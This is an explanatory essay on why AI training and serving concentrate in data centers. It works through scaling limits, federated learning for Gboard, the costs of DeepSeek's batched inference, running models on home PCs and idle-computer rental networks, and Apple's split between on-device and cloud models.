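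Meta has since met a version of this problem in its own data centers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that with about 100,000 chips, something fails every 18 minutes. Restarting takes up to ten minutes, partly because reconnecting the chips takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 chips. A ten-minute restart would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44 percent, for training.

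Their solution is to stop only the affected copy of the model while the others carry on with a slightly smaller batch. When the repaired copy returns, it fetches the current parameters from the others while they keep working, and it contributes a gradient of zero to the step it missed. This raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80 percent. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant harm to the model, though they extrapolated this from tests on 256 chips. The method makes training more tolerant of failures, but the unit that drops out and rejoins is a group of thousands of chips with fast links between them, which is very different from a laptop.

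A cluster of more than 100,000 chips no longer fits in one building. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji et al., 2025) describes the network Meta built for Llama 4, which connects that many chips across several neighboring buildings. A message to another building takes 30 times as long as one within the same rack. Meta therefore keeps all the chips that run one copy of the model close together, and only the gradient exchange between copies crosses between buildings. Meta also widened the narrowest part of the network, from a seventh of full capacity in the Llama 3 cluster to more than a third in the new one.

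Some developers have linked data centers that are farther apart, which reduces efficiency, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. The article adds that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error after its main training, needs fewer exchanges and may be easier to spread out. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the magazine that this was still poorly understood. He considered training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible.

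### Where data centers reach the same limits

Data movement also limits the size of a training run inside a data center. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which explains the paper by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, estimates that a three-month run on H100-era technology could not use its chips efficiently beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, around 500 times the computation used to train Llama 3 405B.

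The limit arises because the number of chips has to grow faster than the work available in each step. A well-balanced model with twice the parameters also trains on twice the text, so it needs four times the computation, and about four times as many chips to finish in the same three months. But the arithmetic in each layer only about doubles per batch, so every chip gets a smaller piece of each matrix. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ FLOP and moves about 3d² numbers to and from memory. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the numbers moved only to a quarter, so as the pieces shrink, the chips eventually spend more time moving numbers than multiplying them.

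Larger batches would postpone this, because they give each chip more work per step. Epoch AI assumes that the useful batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. A more optimistic estimate, from another group's experiments, would move the limit to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. The limit therefore depends heavily on how the critical batch size grows in very large models, and Epoch AI found little solid published research on this.

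Past the efficiency limit, a developer could still pay for more chips and accept that they would often be idle. Latency sets a firmer limit, because the steps have to follow one another and each takes a minimum time. Suppose a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter and its chips exchange results four times per layer in each step. The largest number of parameters N that can finish in time is then

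N = (training time × tokens in the batch) ÷ (80 × layers × latency)

Epoch AI assumes a three-month training run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. This gives a limit of about 400 trillion parameters, or 2 × 10^31 FLOP, which Epoch AI calls the latency wall. The limit depends on the current training method, and larger batches or fewer layers would raise it. Faster hardware would too, but since 2017 latency has improved more slowly than any other important measure of chip performance.

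With a home connection's latency of 50 milliseconds instead of 9 microseconds, the same formula gives about 70 billion parameters, even with unlimited bandwidth. Training a balanced model of that size takes only about a sixtieth of the computation that Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Better home connections could reduce the delay, but distance sets a minimum. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a message between machines 2,000 kilometers apart takes at least 10 milliseconds, more than a thousand times the latency that Epoch AI assumes inside a data center.

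## Gboard: training on data that stays on phones

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, suggests the next word as people type. To improve the suggestions, Google uses federated learning, in which phones train a shared model on their owners' text and send back only the adjusted parameters. Gboard is the best-known large deployment of training on devices. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates the proof of concept to 2017.

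Meta needed a single building for Llama 3 405B because the chips had to exchange so much data. The first federated model that Google described for Gboard had 1.4 million parameters, nearly 300,000 times fewer, so home Wi-Fi was fast enough. Google trained it on phones because they stored text that was hard to collect in any other way.

### Federated averaging step by step

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method for data that is private, or too bulky to upload, and that resembles what the model will meet in use. People write text messages very differently from Wikipedia articles, for example. Training runs in rounds:

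1. The server picks some of the available phones and sends each one the current model.
2. Each phone works through its own text in small batches, adjusting its copy of the model after every batch.
3. Each phone sends its adjusted parameters to the server.
4. The server averages them, giving more weight to phones with more text, and starts the next round with the result.

For K phones, the average is

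w = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + … + (n_K/n)w_K

Here w₁ is the set of parameters that phone 1 returns, n₁ is the number of training examples on that phone, and n is the total for all phones in the round. Suppose that one parameter starts at 0.50 and three phones adjust it:

| Phone | Sentences | Weight | Returned value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
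| C | 600 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| New model | 1,000 | 1.0 | | 0.60 |

The parameter moves to 0.60. An unweighted average would have given 0.57. The server does the same for every other parameter.

The saving comes from the second step, because a phone can process many batches between exchanges, whereas Meta's chips exchanged gradients after every batch. McMahan and colleagues tested this on 10 million social-media posts, treating each of more than 500,000 authors as a separate phone. A next-word model with about 5 million parameters reached the target accuracy after 35 rounds, compared with 820 when each phone sent one gradient per round.

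Averaging works only if the copies stay similar. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition models gave a poor result when the models started from different random parameters, but a model better than either when they started from the same ones. Too much training between exchanges can also stall progress or make the model worse. DiLoCo, a later method for training large models over slow links, derives from federated averaging.

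Adding phones to a round brought diminishing returns. In one digit-recognition test, using 100 simulated phones per round instead of 10 reduced the rounds needed only from 87 to 70.

### The early next-word model

*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) described a Gboard model with a 10,000-word vocabulary. It took up only 1.4 megabytes on the phone, because a keyboard has to respond within about 20 milliseconds without draining the battery. Phones could take part in training only if they had at least 2 gigabytes of memory and were charging, idle and on an unmetered connection.

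Each round used updates from 100 to 500 phones, each of which trained on about 400 sentences. Over 3,000 rounds, which took four or five days, 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on a server, using 7.5 billion sentences from users who had agreed to share snippets of their typing. The table shows how often the top suggestion was right.

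| Test | Previous keyboard model | Trained on a server | Trained on phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared snippets | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Text stored on phones | 12.5% | 15.0% | 15.8% |
| Live use | 5.24% | 5.76% | 5.82% |

Users clicked on the two new models' suggestions about equally often. The phone-trained model's lead was small, and the two training procedures differed in other ways. Hard and colleagues attributed the lead to the phones' better data. The shared snippets were short and came only from Google's apps, while the phones also stored longer text from other apps.

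The phones contributed very little computing power compared with a data center. If the sentences averaged five words, the whole job took about 2.5 × 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about a minute at the speed Meta's chips sustained. The job also required little communication. At four bytes per parameter, the model is 5.6 megabytes, which a 200-megabit connection carries in under a quarter of a second. Sending one gradient for Llama 3 405B over the same connection would take nine hours.

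### Privacy guarantees

Keeping text on the phone does not by itself keep it secret, because the parameters the phone returns depend on what its owner typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) recovered typed words and their order from the updates for Gboard's next-word model.

Google added two protections. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of many phones' updates. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the finished model. The server caps the size of each phone's update and adds random noise to the total, so that for any set of possible models S,

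P(S with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(S without your data) + δ

P is the probability that training produces a model in S. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than thirty Gboard models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and δ of 10^-10. At the lowest ε, your data can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. At the highest, the factor is about 880,000, which guarantees very little, although this is a worst-case limit and actual leakage may be far smaller. The guarantee also depended on Google's server adding the noise as specified.

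Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that by July 2025 every Gboard language model in production that had learned from user data had a guarantee of this kind. But the models were still small. Daly, Eichner and colleagues wrote that federated systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters. McMahan and colleagues had expected communication to be the main constraint, but the main constraint turned out to be the phones' memory and processing power.

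### Synthetic text from data-center models

Google trains its small keyboard models first on public text in a data center, then on private text with federated learning. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Xu, Zhang and Zhang (2024) replaced the public web text with text from large language models. They had the large models pick out topics that people might discuss on their phones, turn articles into chats, and invent messages to family members.

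This raised next-word accuracy on real Gboard text by a relative 22.8 percent before the private stage. After the private stage, the advantage was only slight, though training went faster. Xu and Zhang write that training on real user text significantly improves the models and is "still critical" for launching them. Invented messages were therefore a better substitute for web text than for what people actually type.

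Google also uses synthetic text for the large language model behind Gboard's proofreading feature. Gemini, Google's main family of models, inserts typical mistakes into synthetic messages, and each faulty sentence is paired with the correct one. A small model trained privately on phones then scores these examples. *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications* (2025) describes how the developers combine the scores with results from live tests to give more weight to the most useful examples. Private text on phones therefore helps improve a model that is far too large to train on a phone.

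Some newer Gboard features depend directly on large models. Rambler, which turns rambling speech into tidy text, uses Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, according to *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which powers Gboard Rambler* (Li, 2026). Rambler does not work fully offline, but a similar feature in the rival keyboard SwiftKey does (Gangwar, 2026, *SwiftKey’s answer to Gboard’s Rambler mode has one big privacy advantage*).

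### Training moves to Google's servers

In September 2026 Google described a new system that trains models in a data center. Phones now upload encrypted text instead of adjusted parameters (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*).

The system uses trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that even the machine's operator should be unable to inspect. Before uploading, a phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to use its data. It then encrypts the text, and a separate key service, which also runs in protected hardware, releases the key only to those programs. The keys expire after a set time. Outsiders can inspect the programs, so they no longer have to trust Google's claim that the server adds the noise. They still have to trust the hardware, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that its current generation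 has known security limitations. InfoQ (2025) reported that Google had already used such hardware to find new words for Gboard in more than 900 languages.

The new system reaches more people because each phone does less work. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones over 38 days. Many phones never received a task, and others had to stop before finishing. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

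Having the uploads in one place also lets the server spread each person's contributions evenly over the training run, so the model needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee. In the first 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone contributed more than 3 times, compared with up to 8 in the old system. This cut the necessary noise by nearly half. Google compared the resulting model with the existing one in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. People typed equally well with both, but the new model used a third of the privacy budget (a measure of how much the model could reveal) and took three weeks to train instead of two months.

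In these experiments, as few as 14 server machines did the work that Google had spread over millions of phones. The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need graphics processors in the servers. Google still calls the method federated learning, under a 2024 definition based on people's control over their data rather than on where the computation happens.

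More phones have made Gboard's small models better-fitting and more private, since the same noise matters less when it is added to a larger total. But larger models have depended on the servers, whereas Vinge's scenario implies that capability grows as devices spread.

### Why web text is cheaper than device data

Web text has economies of scale. Its cost per use falls as use grows, because the main costs are collecting and cleaning it, and copying it is nearly free. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has archived more than 250 billion web pages. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated) estimates that this archive contains 130 trillion tokens. Educating Silicon's *how much llm training data is there in the limit* (2024) puts Common Crawl's total funding at about $4 million over 15 years, which works out to roughly 30 million tokens per dollar.

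One team can clean a dataset that many developers then use. FineWeb, a filtered collection of English pages from Common Crawl, has 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Its creators tried removing another 75 percent as duplicates, but models trained on the result did worse. They could test this because they had all the text and could train on different versions of it. Developers cannot read text that stays on phones to find problems in it, and under Gboard's original method, every new experiment required another round of work from the phones.

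Text on phones is also short and repetitive. The snippets that Gboard users shared averaged 4.1 words, and Educating Silicon cites a study that found WhatsApp messages averaged 5.85 words. Next-word prediction needs no separate labels, because the right answer is whatever the person typed next. For most other tasks, someone has to supply the answer. For example, a message thread does not normally show whether the advice in it was correct.

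People who use AI models produce additional useful data, such as follow-up questions, corrections and complaints. When the model runs in a data center, its operator already has the conversations and needs only permission to train on them. In November 2026 Google began letting users save their Gemini chats without contributing them to training, as Bonggolto (2026) reported in *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline*. This gives users more control, but when they agree to training, Google still does not have to collect their chats from millions of phones.

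Developers also produce training data by having a model attempt large numbers of problems and training it on the successful attempts. They can do this in mathematics and programming because software can check many of the answers. The process takes a lot of computation, and the most capable models run in data centers. The volume of text can be very large. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report from early 2024 that OpenAI's systems generated 100 billion words a day. At that rate, they would generate 36.5 trillion words in a year, close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl.

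### If public text runs short

The supply of public text is limited, which could make the text on devices more valuable. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* that data from phones and sensors could fill the gap. They estimate that smartphones produced 33.1 exabytes (33.1 billion gigabytes) of data in five years, and they doubt that synthetic text can match the variety of human writing.

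The table compares estimates of public and private text with the training data of Inkling, an open-weight model that the American lab Thinking Machines released in July 2026. Willison (2026) gives its size.

| Data | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | Educating Silicon |
| Inkling's training data (text, images, audio and video) | 45 trillion | Willison |
| Common Crawl | 130 trillion | Villalobos and colleagues |
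| All web pages in search engines | 510 trillion | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Stored instant messages | 650 trillion | Educating Silicon |
| Stored email | 1,200 trillion | Educating Silicon |

Villalobos and colleagues roughly estimate that messaging apps hold a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion) of private text, and that social media and similar platforms hold about the same amount. By these estimates, there is more private text than text on the public web. But they calculate that using all of it would delay the shortage of training data by only about a year and a half, because training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. They also expect the private text to be of lower quality, and its use to bring legal challenges and serious violations of privacy.

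The 33.1-exabyte figure is a poor guide to the amount of text. At four bytes per token, all stored instant messages would come to about 2.6 petabytes, less than 0.01 percent of the total. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that much device data is noisy and that phone chips are designed to run models rather than train them.

More text of the same kind may also bring only modest gains. By the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, limited data adds about 0.032 to the loss of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. Adding every stored instant message would reduce this to 0.008 if messages were as useful as web pages. That improvement of 0.024 is about an eighth of the gap between the lowest possible losses of a 3-billion-parameter model and a 405-billion-parameter model. Training on the added messages as well would take 44 times as much computation. The formula is unreliable for datasets so much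 larger than those used to fit it, but short messages are probably less useful than web pages.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that demand for text may be growing more slowly than Villalobos and colleagues projected. At 2.4-fold growth a year, training data would have increased from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to about 107 trillion by July 2026. Inkling used less than half of that, even counting images, audio and video. But Inkling is only one model, and other developers may have used much more.

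Even if private text becomes essential, much of it is already in data centers. Educating Silicon estimates that Gmail alone holds about 400 trillion tokens, and it counts copies on companies' servers in its figure for instant messages. Encryption, law and the need to keep users' trust prevent companies from training on this text, and moving the training to phones would only partly address these obstacles.

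Data centers are more likely to lack data from sensors, cars and robots. Villalobos and colleagues think AI will probably have to learn from interacting with the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge about it. Devices will produce much of this data, but developers could still upload a selection of it for training, as Google now does with text from Gboard.

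## DeepSeek's servers: why shared machines answer more cheaply

Serving AI models to users has concentrated in data centers mainly because one machine can answer hundreds of people for little more than the cost of answering one. Slow home connections are not an obstacle to running models elsewhere. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published the parameters of its model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, so anyone whose computer has enough memory can run a copy without contacting DeepSeek. These copies never need to exchange data, because one person's answer does not depend on another's, so the work splits among users as easily as Folding@home's simulations split among volunteers.

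### Reading the parameters once for many users

A language model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Once it has read a parameter, it can use it for many users' tokens. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, works out how many requests a chip should process together in one batch. In the simplest case, with one chip and short conversations, two times matter:

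reading time = p × N ÷ B

arithmetic time = 2 × N × b ÷ C

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the number of requests in the batch and C the chip's speed in FLOP/s. The 2 stands for the multiplication and the addition that each parameter requires per token. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so each token takes as long as the slower of the two steps.

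Reading takes the same time for one user as for a hundred. Extra users therefore cost nothing until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Setting the two times equal gives the efficient batch:

b* = pC ÷ 2B

In batches larger than b*, users wait longer and the cost per token stops falling. The size of the model cancels out of the formula for b*, so b* depends only on the chip and the number format.

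An H100 performs 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s on two-byte numbers and reads 3.35 terabytes per second from memory, which gives an efficient batch of 295 requests, compared with 303 from Erdil's rounded specifications. The result is the same for one-byte numbers, because the chip both reads and calculates with them twice as fast. An H100 that serves one user can therefore use only 1/295 of its arithmetic capacity. The table applies the formula to a model with 8 billion two-byte parameters, on an H100 rented for $2 an hour.

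| Requests in the batch | Time per token | Arithmetic capacity used | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 ms | 0.34% | $2.65 |
| 10 | 4.8 ms | 3.4% | $0.27 |
| 100 | 4.8 ms | 34% | $0.03 |
| 295 | 4.8 ms | 100% | $0.01 |
| 590 | 9.5 ms | 100% | $0.01 |

A phone serving one user leaves a smaller share of its arithmetic capacity idle than a server would, because it has less capacity relative to its memory speed. If we roughly assume that a phone performs 10^12 FLOP/s and reads 50 gigabytes per second, its efficient batch is 20, so a single user can use 5 percent of its capacity. The phone still answers slowly because its speed is limited by how fast it can read its memory.

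Private machines have this disadvantage mostly when generating text. A prompt's tokens are all available at the start, so the chip can process them together, and one person's long document can keep it busy. Speculative decoding makes some of this parallel processing possible during generation. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts each prediction with a probability of 80 percent, a pass produces at most five tokens on average. Even with that gain, a single user would use less than 2 percent of an H100's computing capacity.

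Long conversations reduce the advantage of sharing. The model keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache, and each user has a separate one. In Erdil's example of Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, each user's cache is 36 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens of conversation, so with more than seven users the chips spend longer reading caches than reading the model. DeepSeek designed its models to keep the cache small. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cache of 70 kilobytes per token for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 516 for Llama's 405-billion-parameter model.

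### Why mixture-of-experts models need more users

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for each token. In 58 of its 61 layers, every token goes through one shared expert and 8 of 256 routed experts. This saves a great deal of arithmetic, but it also splits the batch among the experts, so each routed expert receives on average only 1/32 of the tokens. To give each one 295 tokens at a time, DeepSeek would need a batch 32 times larger, or about 9,400 requests.

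Small groups of users gain almost nothing by sharing such a model. If the choice of experts were random, a batch of b requests would need this share of the routed experts in each layer:

1 − (1 − 1/32)^b

| Requests in the batch | Share of experts read | Share read per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 96% | 0.96% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.10% |

Serving ten users together cuts the weights read from memory per user by 90 percent for an ordinary model, but by only 13 percent for DeepSeek-V3, because its users mostly need different experts. In practice, the choice of experts is not quite random. Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, found that with 32 requests their servers ran faster than predicted, because the requests used fewer different experts than the formula assumes.

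Memory is another reason to use larger groups of machines. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than the 640 available on a server with eight H100s, and the caches for thousands of conversations need space too. When Mazurek and Schreiber ran the model on 32 H100s, they ran out of cache memory above 1,024 requests, far short of 9,400.

The efficient batch is smaller on chips that can do less arithmetic per byte of memory bandwidth. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) analyzes a similar DeepSeek model on 16 of Nvidia's H20 chips. An H20 can do an eighth as much arithmetic per byte as an H100, so by the same formula its efficient batch for an ordinary model is about 37. With 64 requests, the DeepSeek model performs about 11 FLOP per byte read, so memory is the bottleneck even on an H20. An H100 could do about 590 FLOP in the time it takes to read a byte, so this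 workload would use only 2 percent of its arithmetic capacity.

DeepSeek gets its large batches by spreading the experts over 144 chips in 18 servers. Each chip holds two routed experts per layer and a copy of the shared one, and receives tokens from users across the whole group. Separate groups of 32 chips process the prompts, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 32 chips as the minimum unit for that stage. A complete system therefore has at least 176 chips, which would cost about $8,400 a day at $2 per chip-hour.

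These chips need fast links. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the chips exchange data at 50 gigabytes per second and each processes 32 tokens at a time, communication takes at least 14.8 milliseconds per token. That limits each user to 67 tokens per second. Over home connections of 200 megabits per second, the same traffic would take about 30 seconds per token.

In Mazurek and Schreiber's calculations, a group of 72 H100s could produce less per chip than a group of 32 at very large batches, because the links between servers became the bottleneck. Batching explains why a few racks of servers are cheaper than a machine for every user, but it does not require a hyperscale data center, since a company could put each group of 176 chips in a different city.

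### One day on DeepSeek's servers

DeepSeek's *Day 6* reports figures for V3 and R1, a reasoning model of the same size, over the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025, Beijing time. Both models are old now, but the figures come from a service with real users.

| | |
|---|---|
| Servers in use | 226.75 on average, 278 at the peak |
| Chips per server | 8 H800s |
| Input tokens | 608 billion, 56.3% of them already in a stored cache |
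| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Output speed | 20 to 22 tokens per second for each answer |
| Output per server while writing | About 14,800 tokens per second |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | $87,072 |
| Theoretical revenue | $562,027 |

These figures suggest that each server works on roughly 700 answers at once, since it writes 14,800 tokens per second in total and about 21 per second for each answer. A group of 18 servers therefore handles a batch of nearly 13,000 answers. DeepSeek splits each batch in two so that the servers can compute one half while exchanging data for the other. Each routed expert then receives about 200 tokens at a time, not far below the ideal 295.

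The chips still fell well short of their peak speed. Each produced 1,850 output tokens per second, and multiplying by the parameters at that rate used only about 7 percent of its one-byte arithmetic capacity. Part of the remaining time went to reading caches and relating each new token to the earlier ones. But 7 percent is 20 times the share a chip could use when serving a single user.

Generating output cost about $0.30 per million tokens at the assumed rental price, or $0.52 including the servers that processed the prompts. LMSYS, an outside group, came close to this performance. Its *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per server on 96 H100s, at $0.20 per million. The two speeds are not directly comparable because the LMSYS test used prompts of 2,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's users had an average of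 nearly 5,000 tokens in the cache.

The revenue figure is much less reliable than the cost figure. DeepSeek calculated it as if every user had paid the full price for R1, which gave a profit of 545 percent of the cost. DeepSeek says its actual revenue was substantially lower because V3 was cheaper, the website and app were free, and prices fell at night. Capital Brief notes that the costs also leave out research and training. The figures therefore show that serving was cheap, but not that DeepSeek made a profit.

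The low cost came partly from making users wait. *Faster MoE LLM Inference for Extremely Large Models* (2025) measured a mixture-of-experts model's output with different numbers of simultaneous requests. Going from 2 requests to 768 increased total output about twentyfold, so output per request fell by about 95 percent. A user who wants very fast answers gives up much of the saving from sharing. Erdil's full model, which includes network delays, suggests that serving DeepSeek-V3 at 116 tokens per second would cost $1.10 per million tokens, with only 247 requests on 54 H100s.

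### Busy servers and idle phones

A shared machine also spends less time idle. Suppose each of a million people has a model writing for them 1 percent of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. If each person had a private device, it would be idle the other 99 percent. On a shared service, an average of 10,000 people would need answers at once. If people acted independently, that number would have a standard deviation of only about 100, so a service with capacity for 10,400 would almost never run out.

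Demand rises and falls together within a region because most people there sleep at the same time. DeepSeek's load was high by day and low at night, when it moved spare servers to research and training. Serving users in other time zones could also fill those servers. The average number of servers in use was 82 percent of the peak, so perfectly even demand would have reduced the number DeepSeek needed by at most 18 percent. That reduction is useful but small compared with the gain from sharing machines at all.

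Distance does little to hinder this kind of sharing. A message takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometers through optical fiber. The user waits for the round trip once, at the start of the answer, and the tokens then arrive in a steady stream.

Still, the best argument for running a language model on a phone is that the owner bought the phone for other uses, so its idle hours cost nothing extra.

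### When the owner has already paid for the device

Running a model on a computer that someone already owns costs little more than the electricity. Zhao and colleagues, who designed DeepSeek's models for large groups of servers, point out that mixture-of-experts models also suit a single user, because a machine serving one person has to read only the parameters that each token uses. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses 21 billion per token, and it can generate nearly 20 tokens per second on a PC with a suitable chip. An ordinary model of similar ability typically generates fewer than ten.

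Hobbyists now run large models this way. *AI On Your Gaming PC* (Williams, 2026) describes Strata, a program that runs a 125-billion-parameter model on gaming hardware. Zhao and colleagues write that even the complete DeepSeek-V3 can run at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server costing about $10,000.

Such a server costs much more per token than DeepSeek's. If it generated text continuously for three years, the hardware alone would cost about $5.30 per million tokens, 18 times DeepSeek's cost for generating output. If it ran two hours a day, the hardware would cost $63 per million tokens. Even for someone who already owns the server, electricity might cost more per token than DeepSeek's entire system. It would cost about $1 per million tokens, assuming the server draws 500 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

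With a smaller model, a PC owner could save a little money by running it at home. A graphics card that reads a terabyte per second could write at most 125 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. If the PC drew 400 watts, the electricity would cost at least $0.13 per million tokens, while Erdil cites a 2024 commercial price of $0.20 for a model of this size. The owner could also work offline and keep the conversation private. The saving is only useful if the small model can do the job, and models that fit on a phone can do even fewer jobs.

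A household with several computers can split the work among them. In September 2026 Nvidia introduced PAIR, free software that links gaming PCs, Macs and other machines on a home network. TechSpot's *Nvidia's PAIR software turns idle home computers into a local AI cluster* (2026) describes the company's ideal family, whose five computers together perform 165 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about a sixth of what one H100 can do if Nvidia counted at the same precision. According to Nvidia, PAIR sends independent requests to different machines. So a family could run several AI agents at once, but PAIR's routing does not combine the machines' memory to hold one larger model.

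### Renting out idle computers

Several companies want to sell computing time on idle home computers. *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) describes two newcomers, Far Labs in Abu Dhabi and Evolving Edge in Texas, and an established company, Salad, which lists more than 60,000 consumer graphics processors active each day. The newcomers plan to serve smaller open models rather than frontier ones.

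Renting out private machines could overcome some of their disadvantages. A rental company can send many customers' requests to the same PC and process them as a batch, and these requests can keep the PC busy while its owner is away. With a small model that fits on one graphics card, the PC would work much like a server in a data center.

Models that need several PCs are harder to serve. Far Labs splits a model into pieces on different machines and claims a latency of 100 milliseconds or less. If that were the delay for each token, the user would get at least 10 tokens per second, which is fast enough to read comfortably. But each additional home connection adds delay. With four machines and 50 milliseconds per link, a token would take at least 200 milliseconds, limiting an answer to five tokens per second. A chain of PCs is also less reliable than a single PC. If ten PCs were each available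 95 percent of the time, all ten would be available at once only 60 percent of the time.

There seem to be no published measurements of how often these networks lose or delay requests. If one PC drops a request, the company can send it to another, which would have to process the whole conversation again unless the company had kept a copy of the cache. Owners also take a risk by letting strangers' work run on their computers. Far Labs and Evolving Edge try to limit this risk by isolating that work from the rest of the machine and encrypting communication.

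More is known about what the owners earn. Darkbloom, a network that sells the spare capacity of Macs, warned its members in October 2026 to expect less money. Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reports that earnings had dropped to $1.23 a day. If that figure is for one Mac, it comes to about $450 a year before electricity costs. In less than five months, the average price of Anthropic's tokens had fallen 77 percent, to $0.62 per million.

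Kydo, a researcher at Darkbloom's developer, Eigen Labs, blamed cheaper data centers, saying that the output of a cluster of Nvidia chips had risen about 20-fold in 2026 and that its operators could cut prices by 90 percent and still make a healthy profit. This is one competitor's estimate, but Darkbloom has little reason to exaggerate the advantage of data centers.

Better software accounts for some of the improvement. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, found that AMD's engineers made DeepSeek's 2026 model V4 run more than 100 times faster on AMD's chips within 26 days of its release. Much of this work was fixing software that had run badly at first. A data center can apply such improvements to thousands of identical chips at once. Home computers can get better software too, but engineers have to adapt it to many more kinds of machine.

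The electricity to run a model on an idle PC costs little, but that cost does not fall when engineers find a faster way to run the model in a data center. Home networks need the same improvements to keep the price advantage that attracts customers.

Another scheme would put data-center equipment at people's homes. Scientific American's *Could the next AI data center be attached to your house?* describes XFRA, whose nodes each have 16 Nvidia graphics processors and three terabytes of memory. Mahadev Satyanarayanan, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the magazine that a node could run a modest-size language model. Each node could serve many users in batches, though it would have far fewer chips than the 176 in DeepSeek's system. XFRA's backers say they can install the equipment faster than anyone can build a large data center. Jonathan Koomey, who has long studied data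 centers' energy use, said the benefits would have to outweigh the economies of scale of purpose-built sites.

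## Apple Intelligence: dividing work between the phone and the data center

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on iPhones, Macs and other Apple devices, runs partly on hardware that its users have already bought. Small language models on the device handle the requests they can, and larger models in data centers handle the rest. Shared servers generate text more cheaply by processing many requests together, but a model on the device works offline and can keep personal data private.

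### Which requests stay on the phone

In June 2026 Apple announced a third generation of models, two for devices and three for servers.

| Model | Where it runs | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | Apple devices | Everyday text features |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | The most capable Apple devices | Dictation, expressive voices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple's chips | Requests too complex for the device |
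| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple's chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centers | Complex reasoning, tasks that use software tools |

AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, about as many as its predecessor. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on the earlier model, recommends the model for summaries, short dialogues and picking out names or dates, but says it "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

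A program called the System Orchestrator chooses a model for each request. It bases the choice on how complex the request is and what personal information the answer needs, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026), which reports a briefing by Apple executives. Apple did not say in its June announcements what share of requests devices handle alone.

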